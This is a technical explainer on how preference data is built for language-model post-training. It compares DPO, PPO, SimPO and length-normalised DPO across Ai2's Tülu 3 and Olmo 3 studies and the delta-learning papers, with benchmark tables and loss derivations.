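UltraFeedback combines prompts from six sources, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models ranging from GPT-4 to Pythia 12B. GPT-4 rated each response on separate aspects, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and also gave it an overall score. Choosing pairs by the average of the aspect ratings gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 for the overall score. Ivison and colleagues recommend aspect ratings partly for this reason, but a difference of 0.7 points between two single runs is weak evidence.

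Ivison and colleagues also trained on subsets of 10,000 prompts with responses from only the strongest, middling or weakest models in the pool. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. Pairs with responses from GPT-4 and its closest rivals did no better than pairs from models such as Alpaca 7B and Falcon 40B. They inferred that the choice of which response to prefer matters more than how good the responses are. However, they did not control for the quality gap within pairs, so wider gaps between the weak models' responses may have made up for their lower quality.

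The source of the prompts made a larger difference. Average scores from training on a single source ranged from 56.7 (811 TruthfulQA prompts) to 58.9 (20,939 FLAN v2 prompts). FLAN v2 gave the highest truthfulness score, UltraChat the highest reasoning score and ShareGPT the highest instruction-following score. No single source came within 2 points of the full dataset. The subsets differed in size, so quantity explains some of these differences, but the sources' different strengths suggest that a broad range of prompts also helps.

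### How Lambert and colleagues built the Tülu 3 pairs

The Tülu 3 pipeline follows UltraFeedback's method with newer models. The team reused prompts from SFT, added unused prompts from the same sources and others from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, and made new ones by adding constraints to existing instructions. For each prompt, four models picked at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones wrote responses. GPT-4o rated the responses, and its average ratings determined the preference pair.

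Suppose four responses to the baker prompt have average scores of 4.75, 4.25, 4.0 and 3.0. The response with 4.75 becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. The gap between the two scores is then 0.5, 0.75 or 1.75, so the contrast is much clearer in some pairs than in others.

| Source of pairs | 8B mix | 70B mix |
|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, one response from the SFT model | 19,444 | 19,444 |
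| SFT prompts, responses from other models only | 96,911 | 96,911 |
| Tülu 2 instructions with added constraints | 65,530 | 65,530 |
| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | 10,792 |
| WildChat prompts used in SFT | 17,207 | 17,207 |
| WildChat prompts not used in SFT | – | 82,783 |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | 41,635 |
| Persona prompts with constraints | 19,890 | – |
| Total | 271,409 | 334,302 |

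Prompts with constraints make up 35 percent of the 8B mix and 23 percent of the 70B mix. This difference may help explain why DPO raised IFEval much more at 8B than at 70B, though the 70B model also started from a higher score.

### What "on-policy" meant

The Tülu 3 team collected on-policy answers once, by having the SFT model answer a set of prompts before DPO began, whereas PPO samples new answers as the model changes. The team paired each answer with one from another model. GPT-4o's ratings decided which of the two was the chosen response, so a pair could move the model toward its own answer or away from it. The SFT model's answers appeared in only 7 percent of the pairs for the 8B model and 6 percent of those for the 70B model.

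Lambert and colleagues tested whether the model's own answers helped by comparing preference pairs built from the same SFT prompts. One dataset used only other models' responses, another included a response from the 8B SFT model in every pair, and a combined version balanced the number of responses from each model. Including the SFT model's responses gave a higher average score than leaving them out.

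The improvement could have come from larger quality gaps between the paired responses, rather than from using the model's own responses. The pool contained much larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, whose answers would often beat an 8B model's by a wide margin, so the on-policy pairs probably had larger gaps on average.

### Prompts, judges and targeted pairs

Adding unique prompts raised scores on several benchmarks, but adding more pairs from the same prompts did not. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, which allow six different pairs, so Lambert and colleagues could expand 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 without adding a prompt. The model trained on the largest set scored about the same on average as the one trained on the smallest, and slightly lower on GSM8K, DROP and AlpacaEval. New prompts are therefore a better use of a data budget than more pairs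 from existing prompts.

It is less clear whether the prompts must also be new to the model. The team compared 100,000 prompts reused from the SFT mixture with 100,000 unused prompts from the same sources, and the unused prompts did slightly better. But in the trials for the 8B mix, adding only reused WildChat prompts gave a higher average score (62.27) than adding both reused and unused ones (61.55). Neither result is firm, because two trials with the same listed ingredients differed by 1.02 points.

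The choice of judge made little difference. Lambert and colleagues had five models rate the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of ratings:

| Judge | Average | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

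The team chose GPT-4o as the judge for its price, ease of use and fast batch service. Llama 3.1 405B came within 0.1 points, so using a closed model was not essential.

Lambert and colleagues also ran the prompts from three public datasets, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, through the new pipeline. The regenerated pairs gave better results than the originals in these tests. Because the pipeline replaced both the responses and the ratings, it is unclear how much each change contributed.

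For precise instructions, the team built pairs differently. GPT-4o rewrote each persona prompt to relax one constraint, and the answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response to the original. In the baker example, the relaxed prompt might no longer ask for exactly two sentences, so a good answer to it could have four sentences and fail the original prompt. The two responses in a pair may be equally fluent and correct, so they differ mainly in the broken constraint.

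Adding these pairs to preference data built from SFT prompts raised both IFEval and the average. Persona pairs for mathematics and coding did not improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average. Lambert and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps DPO can learn one clear thing from a missed constraint, whereas two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in many ways besides correctness.

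Checking constraints with a program helped less. The team generated over 66,000 more pairs and kept the roughly 26,000 whose chosen response met its constraints. These raised IFEval by only 1 point and slightly lowered the average score, so the final mix uses unchecked pairs. The team kept the persona pairs for better instruction-following, although the datasets in the final 8B mix averaged 61.99 with them and 62.27 without them in the mixing trials.

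The best mixes beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. Lambert and colleagues suggested that UltraFeedback helped the 70B model less because most of the dataset's responses came from models weaker than the 70B model. The new mixes were also larger and contained many prompts aimed at IFEval, and either difference could explain part of the lead.

### Training on weaker models' answers

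*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the strength of the responses is decisive by training the Tülu 3 8B SFT model on pairs from small models, using the same preference prompts. One small model wrote every chosen response, and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response. They used no judge and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. The averages below cover eleven tests and exclude safety.

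| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Average after DPO | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3 mix | – | 63.0 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

Pairs that preferred a 3B model's response over a 1.5B model's matched the Tülu 3 mix, although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower (3.98 versus 4.44). Using these pairs also saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o charges. Geng and colleagues got a similar result with OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 55.0 with the small-model pairs and 54.8 with Ai2's preference data.

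The Qwen models were weak on average, but not on every benchmark. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice the SFT model's 31.2, so the rise to 42.6 after DPO is not evidence that a model can learn from a weaker one. IFEval gives better evidence, because training on Qwen's answers raised the SFT model's score from 71.3 to 78.6 even though Qwen itself scored 64.0.

Geng and colleagues explain that DPO learns from the gap, or delta, between two responses. They demonstrated this with the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading, because it had learned to add headings but not to stop at three. When the pairs preferred two headings to three, the average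 fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three, it barely changed from 5.9.

To measure how large a gap is useful, Geng and colleagues formed all 21 possible pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses using the Tülu 3 method. The average score after DPO rose with the gap between the paired models' ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 mix fit the same trend, with a gap above that level.

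The quality of the chosen response still mattered when it was low. Pairs whose chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a much weaker model than the SFT model, helped less than expected from the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the one being trained, better ones added little.

Stronger responses did not always make better preference data. When DPO used the 72B model's answers as the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model's answers as the rejected ones, the trained model ended up worse than before, and both kinds of response became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid good answers, because even the rejected ones were better than its own.

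### Are the model's own answers necessary?

The 3B-over-1.5B pairs contained no responses from the Tülu model, yet they did as well as a mix that included some. On-policy answers were therefore not necessary for a gain of this size, but the experiment does not show whether adding some would have raised the score further.

Geng and colleagues also tested training a model on its own answers. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct answer the same 50,000 Tülu 3 SFT prompts. The 8B model averaged 63.9 on eight tests before this training, 62.7 after SFT on its own answers, 64.3 after DPO that preferred its own answers to the 3B model's, and 63.2 after DPO with the preference reversed. Its own answers helped only when they were the preferred answers in DPO pairs, and then by only 0.4 points. Meta had already tuned this model extensively, which may have left little to gain.

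The model's own answers could still help more under other conditions. Ivison and colleagues cite Tajwar and colleagues (2024), who found on-policy sampling important when the best responses are unlike those the starting model tends to write. Responses generated once before training would provide only part of that benefit.

### Why a gap between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their claim for a much simpler model. A student with weight vector $\theta_0$ sorts inputs $x$ into two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and an ideal vector $\theta^*$ makes no errors. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, supply the chosen label $y_c$ and the rejected label $y_r$. A simplified preference loss changes the student's weights in proportion to

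$$(y_c-y_r)\,x$$

The two terms cancel when the teachers agree, so the student learns only when they disagree, and it then moves toward the chosen teacher's label. If every vector has length 1 and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the average update is proportional to $\theta_c-\theta_r$.

Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. A higher cosine means higher accuracy. The part of the update that points toward the ideal vector is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, even if both are worse than the student. The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. Training begins to help if

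$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0 s>0$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's existing errors. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The first term is about 0.10, so the student improves as long as $s$ is below about 0.12. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of randomly drawn teacher pairs at these accuracies meet the condition, because errors in random directions rarely line up.

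The weak point in applying this to language models is the assumption of randomness. Two models from the same family can differ systematically in ways unrelated to quality, such as answer length, and a student model can learn those differences too.

### Preference pairs for a reasoning model

Ai2 used the same idea for Olmo 3 Think, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Ai2 could not assemble the varied pool that the Tülu 3 pipeline needs because reasoning was publicly available from only a few open models.

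Further SFT on the 32B model's responses had made Olmo 3 Think worse. DPO improved the model when those responses were paired with much poorer ones, even though neither response in a pair came from Olmo. Ai2 filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, reasoning that a mistake in a rejected response may only increase the contrast. It also found that stopping training early was important, so it tuned the number of pairs.

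In the 2024 comparison, preference training mainly improved truthfulness and instruction-following. For Olmo 3 at 7B, DPO instead added 5.0 points on AIME 2024 and 2.7 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. It also improved coding but slightly lowered IFEval. The Olmo 3 pairs were built around a difference in reasoning ability, and precise instructions made up only 11 percent of the prompts. The skills DPO improves seem to depend on how the two responses in a pair differ.

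For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 had a varied pool of models available. It combined preference pairs chosen by model size with pairs chosen by an LLM judge, and found that each kind helped in ways the other did not.

The same preference pairs do not work equally well in every training setup. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes applying DPO to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, using Ai2's 7B Think data. The first attempt scored below the SFT model, although the same recipe had caused no such loss in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. DPO began to help after the developers turned off two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the subnetworks. They had set these mechanisms for the higher learning rates of earlier stages.

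### When two models are not enough

The strongest challenge to pairing by model size comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which an LLM judge had ranked pairs of responses from many models. They kept the prompts but generated new responses with a larger and a smaller model from the same family, and always preferred the larger model's response. The table shows the effect on OLMo 2 1B, with the two-model results averaged over several pairs of models.

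| | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 61.6 | 26.9 | 14.6 | 51.9 | 38.8 |
| Change with many models and a judge | +7.8 | +4.5 | +0.6 | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| Change with two models | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

Six other models, from 1.5B to 8B parameters, showed the same pattern. When trained on pairs with Qwen3 4B's answer chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's, three got worse, and the other three stayed level or gained much less than with the original data.

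Curci and colleagues blame features that identify which model wrote a response. Suppose the chosen model uses a certain kind of formatting in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model does so in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only whether that formatting is present, and guesses when both responses are alike, can identify the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\left|p_c-p_r\right|$$

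If the shares are 90 and 30 percent, the accuracy is 80 percent, even with no information about whether the answers are right. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not lower this accuracy. In a varied pool, the model that uses the formatting more often writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so the formatting differences partly cancel.

The data contained such clues. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than the 0.6B model's in 82 percent of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55 percent of pairs in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length, yet they also gave poor results. On GSM8K prompts, a simple classifier that saw only formatting separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 83 percent for one of the OLMo 2 pairs and 100 percent for another pair of models (50 percent is guessing and 100 is perfect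 separation). During DPO, the trained models also learned to tell chosen from rejected responses about 27 percentage points more accurately on two-model data, without improving on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting clues and retrain, so the evidence that these clues caused the poor results is indirect.

They tested whether a wider pool of models helps without a judge. They sorted models into three tiers by benchmark scores and, for each prompt, preferred a response from a higher tier to one from a lower tier. The resulting data came from nine models. Compared with the average two-model dataset, the gain from DPO rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5 4B, but fell from 0.14 to 0.06 for Mistral 7B. Variety therefore explained part of the difference, but the results stayed well below those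 with the judged data.

These findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of Ai2's data on both an 8B Tülu model and OLMo 2 7B. Differences between the experiments might explain the conflict. Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 3B-over-1.5B pair that had worked best, and they trained mostly smaller or older models. One of their pairs, Gemma 2 27B over 9B, used models far larger than most of those they trained, much like the 72B-over-32B data that had hurt performance in the earlier study. But pairs that used the tiny Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected answers also failed, so a poor match in strength cannot be the whole explanation.

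The judge's contribution is also hard to isolate. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5 percent of the time, and the new labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. A judge may matter more in a varied pool than with only two generators, because size and family are then poor guides to which answer is better, and the judge's choices keep one model's habits from always appearing in the preferred answers. For a developer who can afford it, the Tülu 3 arrangement of many generators and a judge is the safer choice. Two-model pairs are much cheaper, but they need to be checked against benchmarks before anyone relies on them.

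## Does PPO beat DPO?

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained models with PPO and DPO on the same labelled data, and PPO scored slightly higher on average. A few months later, Lambert and colleagues chose DPO for Tülu 3 because PPO did no better in their tests and took far more compute. Neither study tuned the two algorithms equally, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that training on fresh responses from the model being trained, which DPO can also do, matters more than the choice between PPO and DPO.

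### One PPO step

PPO repeats the same four operations thousands of times:

1. **Generate.** The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. Ivison and colleagues used 64 prompts per batch and allowed up to 1,024 tokens per response.
2. **Score.** The reward model gives each finished response a single score, which counts as a reward for the last token. Every token also carries its own share of the KL penalty, $-\beta\log\left(\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\right)$.
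3. **Estimate the advantage.** Before each token, the value model predicts the total reward still to come. The advantage is $A_t=G_t-V_t$, where $G_t$ is the total that actually followed and $V_t$ is the prediction.
4. **Update.** PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

The update maximises

$$\min\left(\nu_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\nu_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

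where $\nu_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.2 in both Ai2 studies.

Suppose the policy answers the baker prompt and the reward model scores the answer 2.0. The KL penalties total 0.1, so the total reward is 1.9. If the value model predicted 1.5 at the start, the first token's advantage is 0.4, and PPO makes that token more likely. If the token's probability was 0.30 when the policy generated it, the objective stops growing once the probability passes 0.36. This limit matters only when PPO updates the policy several times on the same responses. Ivison and colleagues made one update per batch because more had destabilised training.

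Because PPO scores fresh responses, the reward model can correct problems that appear during training. For example, if short answers score well, the policy may start to reply with just "18", which breaks the two-sentence instruction. A good reward model will give that reply a low score, whereas DPO's fixed pairs may contain nothing like it.

Generating responses took more than 95 percent of PPO's training time, so Ivison and colleagues sped up this step by generating responses to 512 prompts at once and then making eight updates. The later updates therefore used responses from a slightly older policy. This cut training from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1. The drop may be noise, because they report 62.2 elsewhere for what they describe as the same default setup.

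### Five datasets with the same labels

For the main comparison, Ivison and colleagues again started from the Tülu 2 13B SFT model. They trained it with DPO on each of five preference datasets, using the 60,908-pair versions of the larger ones. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and generated responses to the same prompts. The last five columns of the table give PPO's score minus DPO's.

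| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
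| Mean difference | | | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on each of the five datasets, with a mean lead of 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues found this lead statistically significant in a paired test (p < 0.05). The mean lead falls to 0.6 points if PPO's UltraFeedback score is taken as 61.7 instead of 62.2.

PPO's coding gain over DPO is the only one that appears on every dataset. The safety gain comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO badly damaged safety and PPO damaged it less. Most of the reasoning gain and most of the loss in truthfulness come from Nectar. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset for both algorithms, PPO also improved truthfulness.

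Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, even without an example to copy, and they suggest this as a cause of the reasoning gains. This behaviour could plausibly come from training on the model's own responses, since those can include worked solutions, which the reward model can score more highly.

The paper repeats the comparison on Llama 3.0 8B, first trained on the Tülu 2 instruction mixture. In its table, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8B reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model 65.8. One sentence in the paper says that DPO performed better than PPO, but it describes this as matching the earlier experiments, so it probably has the two names reversed.

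PPO outperformed DPO but took much longer to train. A 13B PPO run on UltraFeedback took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

### Better reward models helped less than expected

PPO depends on its reward model, so a better reward model should produce a better assistant. Ivison and colleagues tried enlarging the reward model from 13B to 70B parameters and replacing its UltraFeedback training data with a mixture of six datasets containing about four times as many pairs.

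Each reward model was then tested on its own, with RewardBench and a best-of-16 test. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. In the best-of-16 test, the SFT model writes 16 responses to each question and the reward model picks one. Without a reward model to pick among its responses, the SFT model scored 46.0 on GSM8K.

| Reward model and data | RewardBench | GSM8K, best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
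|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

Training the 13B reward model on the mixture raised its RewardBench score by 18.8 points, but the assistant trained with it scored 0.6 points lower. The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback produced the best assistant, but that assistant scored only 0.6 points higher than the one trained with the 13B version, and most of the gain came from GSM8K. RewardBench was therefore a poor guide to choosing a reward model for PPO.

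On GSM8K, using the 70B mixture reward model to choose among 16 responses from the SFT model gave 67.5, while PPO training with the same reward model gave 51.5. The reward model could pick out correct solutions that PPO did not teach the policy to write reliably. One likely reason is that best-of-16 only requires ranking responses the SFT model already produces, while PPO moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which can include unusual responses that the reward model misjudges.

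The experiments with the KL penalty fit this explanation. With the 13B reward model, weakening the penalty sharply lowered the average score. The 70B reward model worked with a weaker penalty, so the team set β to 0.0325 for it instead of 0.05. The AlpacaEval 2 score, however, was highest at the weakest penalty tested, even as the GSM8K score fell. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval, so a policy that exploits the reward model can still score well on it.

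Longer training had a similar effect. Over three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but IFEval peaked halfway through the first pass and GSM8K peaked at the end of that pass. A developer who tracked only AlpacaEval would miss this overoptimisation.

### Prompts that match the test

PPO needs no labelled responses for its training prompts, so a developer can choose prompts close to the intended use. Ivison and colleagues tested this with GSM8K's training problems, without their answers. With a 70B reward model, PPO on these prompts raised the GSM8K score from 46 to 62, compared with 58 for the best run on the full set of UltraFeedback prompts.

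The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. Its training data probably included too little mathematics for it to score responses to the other prompts reliably. Matching the prompts to the test therefore helps only if the reward model can also score the responses accurately.

For general use, the team mixed mathematics and coding prompts into UltraFeedback and kept the total at 60,908 prompts. The average score fell slightly with all four reward models, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. On Llama 3.0 8B, the same change cut the average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. About half of that drop came from reasoning, which fell by 20 points. The paper does not explain the drop, but it shows that settings that work on one base model can fail badly on another.

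### How length normalisation works

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues reconsidered the algorithm as well as the data, and chose length-normalised DPO. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio in the DPO loss is a sum over tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

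Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. If training changes every token's log-probability by the same amount, the total for a 200-token response changes four times as much as the total for a 50-token one. Long responses therefore have more influence on the loss. People and LLM judges both tend to prefer longer responses, so this can strengthen a bias already in the data. Length normalisation replaces each sum with an average:

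$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

The averages are much smaller than the sums, so β has to be larger. Suppose training raised the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.04 and lowered that of every token in a 50-token rejected response by 0.04. The table shows the resulting loss, which was 0.69 before training.

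| Loss | Chosen response has 50 tokens | Chosen response has 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.1 | gap of 4, loss 0.51 | gap of 10, loss 0.31 |
| Normalised, β = 0.1 | gap of 0.08, loss 0.69 | gap of 0.08, loss 0.69 |
| Normalised, β = 5 | gap of 0.08, loss 0.51 | gap of 0.08, loss 0.51 |

With normalisation and β at 0.1, the loss has barely moved. The model would have to change its token log-probabilities 50 times as much to bring the loss down to 0.51. If β is too small, the model can therefore move far from its starting point before the loss levels off. When both responses have $L$ tokens, a normalised β has the same effect as a standard β of $\beta/L$. A normalised β of 5 is equivalent to a standard β of 0.1 for 50-token responses and 0.01 for 500-token ones.

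Lambert and colleagues also tried SimPO, a related method with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c|x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r|x)-\gamma\right)$$

*RainbowPO* (2024) lists three differences between SimPO and DPO: SimPO normalises for length, has no reference model, and adds a margin γ. Leaving out the reference model saves memory, but then nothing explicitly keeps the trained model close to its starting point. The margin sets how far the chosen response's average log-probability should exceed the rejected one's. Experiments in *SimPO* (2024) support the length normalisation. Without it, the trained model's scores rose strongly with response length, and the model learned poorly from pairs where the better response was shorter.

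### Settings moved the scores more than algorithms did

Lambert and colleagues compared the algorithms on an early Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint with UltraFeedback data. The checkpoint averaged 55.7 before preference training.

| Algorithm | Learning rate | β | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO, γ = 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
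| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0325 | 1 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

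The four algorithms' best scores range from 52.9 to 57.3, a difference of 4.4 points. Scores for length-normalised DPO alone vary by 10.5 points across six runs, only two of which beat the checkpoint they started from. If it had been run only with β = 2, it would have ranked last of the four.

Across the six runs, raising β, lowering the learning rate and making fewer passes each increased the score. All three changes keep the model closer to its starting point. Going from three passes to one, with everything else fixed, added 3.9 points.

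The table therefore cannot show that length normalisation itself made the difference. Lambert and colleagues tried standard DPO once, with three passes. At three passes and the same learning rate, length-normalised DPO did better than standard DPO in only one of four runs, and by half a point. If a single pass had helped standard DPO half as much as it helped the normalised version, the two would have been almost level. The 2024 study also lists 0.01 as its best β for DPO, a value that does not appear in this table. (It attributes that value to the Tülu 2 recipe, which reported 0.1, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

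PPO had two runs, with settings copied from the 2024 experiments on an older base model. SimPO also had two runs, although it has an extra setting to choose. *ξ-DPO* (2026) examines why SimPO's β and γ are hard to set, and proposes a replacement with one setting that a developer can calculate from the data.

SimPO did much better in a later test, in which Geng and colleagues trained the released Tülu 3 8B SFT model on their best small-model pairs. It raised the average by 5.2 points to 62.4, one point below DPO. They tried four combinations of β and γ and two dataset sizes. These included both combinations that had failed for Lambert and colleagues, so better values of β and γ may not explain the improvement. The preference data and the starting checkpoint also differed. Whatever the reason, SimPO's last place in the Tülu 3 table is weak evidence of how it performs in general.

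In the release announcement, Lambert and colleagues wrote that results were roughly similar across algorithms with better tuning and length normalisation. The evidence supports this statement better than a ranking of the algorithms. The final recipe used length-normalised DPO with β = 5 and one pass over the data.

### A second comparison, with the cost included

Later in the project, Lambert and colleagues compared PPO with DPO more carefully. They trained a reward model on one of their DPO mixtures, ran PPO on the same prompts, and varied the KL penalty and learning-rate warm-up. The best PPO runs had average scores slightly below DPO's.

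PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. With eight GPUs per node, PPO used about 448 GPU-hours, 14 times DPO's 32. The team trained the reward model only once and did not try to improve it, since earlier work had shown that reward-model benchmarks predict PPO results poorly. They acknowledged that more tuning might have raised PPO's score.

For a project that trains hundreds of models to choose its data, the compute each experiment needs matters more than a small difference in the final score. One PPO experiment takes as much compute as fourteen DPO experiments, and in 2024 better data had produced larger gains than changing the algorithm. Lambert and colleagues used PPO only for the last stage, where a program checks the answers.

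### Online DPO and rejection sampling

Two other methods could offer some of PPO's benefits with fewer resources. The first is online DPO, in which the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the usual DPO loss is applied to the pair. Lambert and colleagues used a reward model as the judge, training it first on about 80,000 general preference pairs and then on mathematics pairs that included the language model's own answers. Starting from a Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint, they ran online DPO for 200,000 episodes on mathematics problems. GSM8K scores improved little or not at all, and MATH scores fell. They tried several sampling temperatures and KL penalties but did not pursue the method further.

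In rejection sampling, the model writes several new responses to each SFT prompt, and a judge picks the best. That response goes into a new SFT dataset, the others can serve as rejected responses for DPO, and the whole pipeline runs again. Lambert and colleagues found that the gains were too small to justify the compute. Publicly available models were often poor at picking the best candidate. Results were much better when the original response was among the candidates. GPT-4o or another strong source had written most of the originals, so an 8B model's attempts would often have been worse.

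Both failures suggest that the judge was the weakest component. But the trials were limited, and later work got much better results from online DPO.

### Why the two Ai2 studies disagree

The two studies' results differ little. PPO led DPO by 0.7 points in the earlier 2024 study and trailed it slightly in Tülu 3. Each study also probably understated the performance of the algorithm it ranked lower.

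In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained DPO for three passes over the data. They varied its β and learning rate in pilot runs but report no trial with fewer passes. For PPO, they tried up to three passes and settled on one. Lambert and colleagues later gained 3.9 points by reducing the number of passes, using the same UltraFeedback data and a normalised loss. A third of that gain would have erased PPO's 1.2-point lead over DPO on UltraFeedback.

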